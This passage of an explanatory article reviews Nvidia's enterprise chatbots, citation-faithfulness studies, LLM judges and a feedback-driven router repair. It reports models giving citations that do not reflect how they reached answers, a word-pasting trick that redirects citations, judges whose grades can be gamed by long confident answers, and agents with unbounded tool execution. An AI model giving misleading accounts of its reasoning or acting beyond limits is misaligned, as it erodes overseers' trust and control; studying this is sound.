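The document may still not support the answer. For example, the passage about overnight parking might concern visitors, while the answer is about employees. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often quoted text fails to support a claim in a setting much like a company chatbot. They gave fourteen LLMs sections of four medical guidelines, asked 222 questions, and told the models to back every claim with an exact quotation. In the best models, the quotations fully supported 72% to 78% of claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 75.6%. If failures were independent, all the claims in a three-claim answer would be fully supported only 43% of the time at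 that rate.

Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. Nearly all the rest had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85%, so the model had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up. But a busy reader who sees only the quotation can't tell whether the model quoted too little or made the claim up.

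A citation that fully supports an answer shows readers where to check it, which is a form of transparency, but doesn't explain why the model gave that answer. In the 2024 brief, however, Nvidia said that RAG improves explainability because references to sources provide "clear reasoning behind generated responses". *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, also from 2024, gives the example of a question about the capital of Germany. A model may have learned the answer in training and then cite a document that happens to agree, in which case the citation is correct even though the document played no part in the answer.

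Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed how loose the connection between an answer and its citation can be. When they asked a small model, "Who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*?", it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words from that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available. The trick worked on 9% to 15% of the claims across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and on 3% in a fourth set based on other web pages.

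Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, swapped parts of another small model's internal calculations between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. They concluded that the model could produce a citation through a separate process running alongside the one that produced the answer, and that this process relied on shortcuts such as matching a name in the question to the same name in the document. Larger models may behave differently.

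The employee with the parking question doesn't need an explanation, because the policy page answers it. The rejected applicant in Akkiraju's loan example would need more than a link to the bank's lending policy, which would show the rules but not how the model applied them to that person. A company that needs to justify decisions about people therefore can't rely on citations alone.

### Testing, and who marks the answers

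Readers can check a citation only after the chatbot has answered, so Akkiraju and colleagues recommended testing it beforehand with a set of questions and agreed answers that represent everything it should handle. They advised rerunning the full set after every change to the prompt, because LLMs can be very sensitive to wording. For example, an instruction to keep answers short might improve a reply about parking but remove a vital exception from one about health cover. The team and colleagues who test the company's defences by attacking them were preparing a similar set of security tests to repeat with each major version.

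The paper advises companies to plan for long test cycles because people have to check the answers. This is a useful corrective to an episode of *The Art of AI* in which, according to Podchaser's description, Akkiraju and the host, Jerry Cuomo, discussed how work that once took expert data scientists months now takes far less time.

Using one language model to grade another system's output, known as LLM-as-a-judge, can save time. Akkiraju and colleagues warned that a judge could reinforce its own biases and create a "self-fulfilling prophecy". For instance, if the judge gives higher grades to long, confident answers, developers who tune a chatbot to raise its grades will make its answers longer and more confident, and the rising grades will seem to show that it has improved. The team used automated grading to supplement human evaluation, which it called unmatched in quality. Scout's test tools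 included Ragas, which relies on LLM judges.

More recent evidence supports the caution. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight LLM judges on whether a source supports a claim, using a deliberately hard set in which only 18.4% of claims had support. The best judge scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. If both were 0.75, in a set of 1,000 claims, 184 of them supported, the judge would correctly approve 138 and wrongly approve 46, so a quarter of its approvals would be mistakes. The differences between the eight judges were within the margin of error, so paying for a more expensive one might not help.

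The Nvidia team also compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with several open models, which a company can run on its own servers without sending its employees' questions to an outside supplier. On about 245 questions from NVHelp's field, Meta's Llama 3 70B did well on several aspects of answer quality and responded acceptably fast. With so few questions, a score of 80% could be off by about five points either way, and newer models have since overtaken all those tested. Nvidia also had an interest in the result, because it sells the hardware on which companies run open models. Still, at least one recent test supports the finding that open models can come close. In the 2026 medical study, the quotations from the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro fully supported 72% of its claims, less than four points behind GPT-5.4.

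## The 2025 Nvidia study of correcting a chatbot with employee feedback

NVInfo, Nvidia's chatbot for general company knowledge, was still in early testing when Akkiraju and colleagues described it in 2024. By the following year, more than 30,000 employees had access to it, and about 800 used it each week, asking some 2,000 different questions. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) explains how Nvidia used complaints about the chatbot's answers to repair it. Akkiraju is the last of the study's twelve authors.

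A data flywheel is a repeating cycle in which developers improve a system with the data produced by people using it. Nvidia's version has four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The team borrowed them from an IBM design for software that adjusts itself to changing conditions.

### One complaint, from wrong answer to repair

When an employee asks NVInfo a question, an LLM that acts as a router sends it to one of seven specialised components. These cover financial results, IT help and HR benefits, internal web pages, public holidays, café menus, staff, and company policies.

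One employee asked, "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" The router sent the question to the holidays component, which has calendars of public holidays but not the rules on annual leave. The chatbot replied that it didn't have enough information, and the employee gave the answer a thumbs-down.

To monitor the chatbot, the team logs every step of an answer, including which component the router chose and how long each step took. Every four hours a program combines these records with the ratings, so developers can see what happened before a bad answer. In the analysis step, a judge model flags questions that may have gone to the wrong component, and subject experts check them. The Canadian question should have gone to the policies component.

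The team then plans a repair by adding the corrected examples to a training set and choosing a model to fine-tune, which means training an existing model further on examples of one particular task. Finally, it releases the new model. After the repair, the router sent the Canadian question to the policies component, and the chatbot answered from the Canada Vacation Policy.

Shukla and colleagues don't say whether this question was in the training set. If it was, the correct result may show only that the router had learned that one case. Questions about leave that weren't in the training set would be a better test.

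### What the complaints were about

The team collected 1,224 ratings in three months, 729 positive and 495 negative. If the number of questions stayed steady, employees rated about one answer in twenty. Because dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, the 40% share of negative ratings isn't a reliable estimate of the share of bad answers.

Nvidia's two accounts differ on where the ratings came from. According to the study, they came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in the first three months after release. But in the talk *Keeping AI Agents Useful with Data Flywheels*, Arunagiri (2025), a member of Nvidia's generative AI team, said the company sent employees a form asking them to submit a few questions and rate the answers. Employees who are asked to try a chatbot may ask different questions from those who need an answer.

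Ratings also miss mistakes that nobody notices. A refusal is obvious, but if the chatbot had given the Canadian employee the American vacation allowance, the employee might have believed it and clicked thumbs-up.

| Cause of the complaint | Negative ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Router chose the wrong component | 26 | 5.25% |
| System rephrased the question badly | About 16 (estimate) | 3.2% |
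| Everything else | 453 | 91.5% |

The team repaired only the first two causes, so even perfect repairs would have left more than nine in ten complaints unaddressed. The rest could come from searches that missed the right document, poor ranking, invented facts, wrong citations or badly written answers. Shukla and colleagues call routing and rephrasing the two "dominant sources of failure", which their own figures contradict, though they also say the later stages need more work. Routing was still a good place to start because it comes first, so a mistake there spoils everything that follows. It is also easy to test, because a question usually has one right component.

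The error counts are uncertain. The study gives 26 routing errors in one place and 32 in another without explaining the difference. For rephrasing, reviewers found 10 errors in 250 complaints, which is 4%, not 3.2%. The reviewers concentrated on questions to the internal web pages component, so the rate may not apply to the other six components. Even with the higher figures, about 90% of complaints would have other causes.

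### The judge model's false alarms

The judge model flagged 140 of the 495 disliked answers as routing errors, but people confirmed only 32 of them (23%). The other 77% were false alarms. Shukla and colleagues report that the judge detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%", apparently mistaking the share of false alarms for a success rate. The true detection rate is unknown, because neither account mentions a search for routing errors among the 355 answers the judge did not flag.

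The judge's instructions may explain some of the false alarms. Their 17 worked examples mention only four of the seven components. In one example, a question about a named person belongs to the help or policies component, although NVInfo has a separate component for staff. A judge that followed this example would flag a correct choice as a mistake.

Even so, the judge saved work, because people had to check only 140 answers for routing errors instead of 495. Without this check, if the team had added all 140 flagged questions to its 729 other training examples, 108 of the 869 labels, or one in eight, would have marked a correct routing choice as wrong. This supports the caution about automated grading in the 2024 paper.

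### A smaller router with the same score

The original router was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Models with fewer parameters are usually faster and cheaper to run, so the team tested whether a smaller one could do the same job.

| Parameters | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 96% | Not fine-tuned | 0.26 seconds |
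| 8 billion | 14% | 96% | 0.08 seconds |
| 3 billion | 53% | 94% | Not reported |
| 1 billion | 14% | 94% | Not reported |

The 8-billion-parameter model matched the original and responded about 70% faster. Employees would hardly notice, because the new router saved only 0.18 seconds of the roughly 12 seconds that a complete answer took. The saving in equipment matters more. The router now needed one graphics processor instead of two, according to an Nvidia post promoting NeMo, the software the team used for the repairs. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this result too.

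The rise from 14% to 96% makes fine-tuning look more powerful than it was. With seven components to choose from, random guessing would score about 14% if all were equally common. Oddly, the 3-billion-parameter model also did far better than the 8-billion one. Arunagiri warned on a slide that the team had written the prompt for the 70-billion-parameter model and that it might not suit the others. Prompt-tuning, which adapts the input without changing the model, raised the 8-billion model's score to 86%, so a poor match between model and prompt probably caused much of the early failure. This supports Arunagiri's advice that companies should not reject a small model because of its first score.

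After removing duplicates, the team had 685 examples and kept 274 (40%) for testing. With so few questions, the 96% score could be off by more than two points either way, so the two smallest models may be as good as the one Nvidia chose.

A larger doubt is whether the labels were correct. Before removing duplicates, the team had 729 original examples and 32 corrections. The number of positive ratings was also 729, which suggests, though the study doesn't say so, that the team counted the old router's choice as correct whenever an employee liked the answer. If so, the test would mostly measure agreement with the old router. The old router would score 95.8% (729 of 761), and so would a new router that copied all its choices, including its mistakes.

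The match could be a coincidence. According to Arunagiri, the team measured the 96% before it collected the ratings, so the figure may come from a different set of questions. The team could settle this most simply by reporting how the new router did on the confirmed mistakes alone. About 13 of the 32 mistakes would have been in the test set if the team split them in the same proportion as the rest.

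### Rephrasing and the missing final score

The second repair changed how NVInfo rewrites questions before searching. An employee asked about the role of the "RESS planning team", and the system searched for the "Resource Planning team". At Nvidia, RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services, so the search failed.

The reviewers corrected four of their ten examples of bad rephrasing by hand. They gave these and pages from the company's internal website to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which generated about 5,000 questions with suitable rephrasings. The team used 80% of them for training, 10% for checks during development and the last 10%, about 500, for the final test. Accuracy rose from 73.8% with the old 70-billion-parameter model to 77.5% with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter one, and response time fell from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds.

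The gain in speed is clear, but the 3.7-point gain in accuracy could be due to chance. If the two scores are independent, the typical chance gap on 500 questions (the standard error of the difference) is about 2.7 points, and two equally good models would differ by at least 3.7 points about one time in six. Both models probably answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could give a firmer result, but Shukla and colleagues don't report one.

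The test also favoured the new model, because the same 405-billion-parameter model had written both the test and thousands of the training examples. The new model may have learned the style of those examples as well as Nvidia's vocabulary. Real employees make spelling mistakes, leave out context and use abbreviations that don't appear in the four original examples. Testing on a few hundred of their questions, with rephrasings checked by people, would give a more reliable score.

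Shukla and colleagues also do not report whether NVInfo's answers improved overall. Before the repairs, an LLM judge gave the chatbot 4.2 out of 5 for correctness on a standing set of about 300 questions. They give no score or share of negative ratings from after the repairs. Nvidia made two parts of the chatbot faster without an evident loss of accuracy, but employees may not have received noticeably better answers.

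### Human checks and staged release

People took part at every stage. Employees rated answers, subject experts corrected the labels, and in Arunagiri's account an administrator or engineer decides whether to deploy a new model. Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing the new model to a small group first while the team monitors its accuracy, speed and ratings. They also want a rollback procedure so the team can quickly restore the old model if the new one does worse.

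A staged release limits the damage from a bad model, but a small group produces little feedback. If Nvidia gave a new router to 5% of users, they would ask about 100 questions a week and rate about five of the answers. If the router's error rate had doubled from 4% to 8%, it would misdirect eight questions instead of four, and the employees might not rate any of those answers. The team would have to wait weeks for enough feedback or rerun its standing set of questions before each release.

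The team also tracks behaviour, such as employees repeating a question or abandoning a session. These signals are more common than ratings but harder to interpret. Someone who leaves after one answer may have given up or found what they needed.

Shukla and colleagues report that few employees gave feedback and that reading 250 complaints by hand took too long to be practical on a larger scale. Company policy restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, and privacy law required the team to remove personal information. Removing it protects employees but can make a fault harder to diagnose. If the team deleted the country from a question about leave, for example, nobody could tell whether the chatbot had used the wrong country's rules.

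The researchers hope to automate more of the error analysis and reduce human review, but the judge model's false alarms are a reason to go slowly. The Female Quotient reports that Akkiraju sees AI as a "force multiplier" for human expertise. Unlike a fully automatic version, the routing repair fits that description well, since the judge model narrowed the search and people made the decisions.

### Employees outside the United States

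The study's appendix contains an example that bears on fairness. An employee wrote, "I am based in the netherlands, when is pay day?" The system rephrased this as a search for pay dates in the United States. The team corrected the rephrasing and used the example, along with instructions that called for location keywords, to generate training data.

One such mistake doesn't prove that NVInfo serves foreign staff worse. But if such mistakes happened regularly, they would be an undesirable bias in the sense of the 2018 IBM paper, and could give people wrong information about their pay or leave. Neither the main text nor the appendix compares results by country, language or any other group of users. The team could test for this by asking the same questions about pay and leave for different countries and comparing the share of correct answers.

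Complaints alone are unlikely to reveal whether the router does worse for small offices. An office with 1% of NVInfo's users would produce about five of the 495 negative ratings if its staff complained at the average rate. At the average rate of routing errors, probably none of the five would concern routing. Shukla and colleagues found that the router did worse on some rare kinds of question because it had too few examples of them, and they added more. They could do the same for small offices, but someone would first have to check for a gap.

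### From answering questions to taking action

In January 2026 Akkiraju gave a keynote at the Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences about AI agents, which act as well as answer questions. In her abstract, in the conference's *Keynote Addresses*, she recommends guardrails that depend on a person's role, fixed rules around the parts that an LLM controls, and records of what each agent does. She presents data flywheels as a way to keep a system's performance from declining. She also lists dangers, including "unbounded tool execution", in which an agent keeps using other software without adequate limits.

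She was also due to join a panel at Nvidia's GTC conference with managers from Cisco, LinkedIn and Google DeepMind. Cisco (2026) said the panel's topics included how to govern agents and maintain trust and transparency.

A data flywheel offers less protection once a system can act. An employee who gets a bad answer about vacation days can click thumbs-down and ask someone in HR. If an agent orders the wrong equipment, the complaint comes after the purchase, and restoring the old model doesn't cancel the order. Such an agent needs a spending limit, or a person's approval before it buys anything. Akkiraju's abstract includes human workflows as part of a company's AI system but doesn't specify which actions a person should approve.
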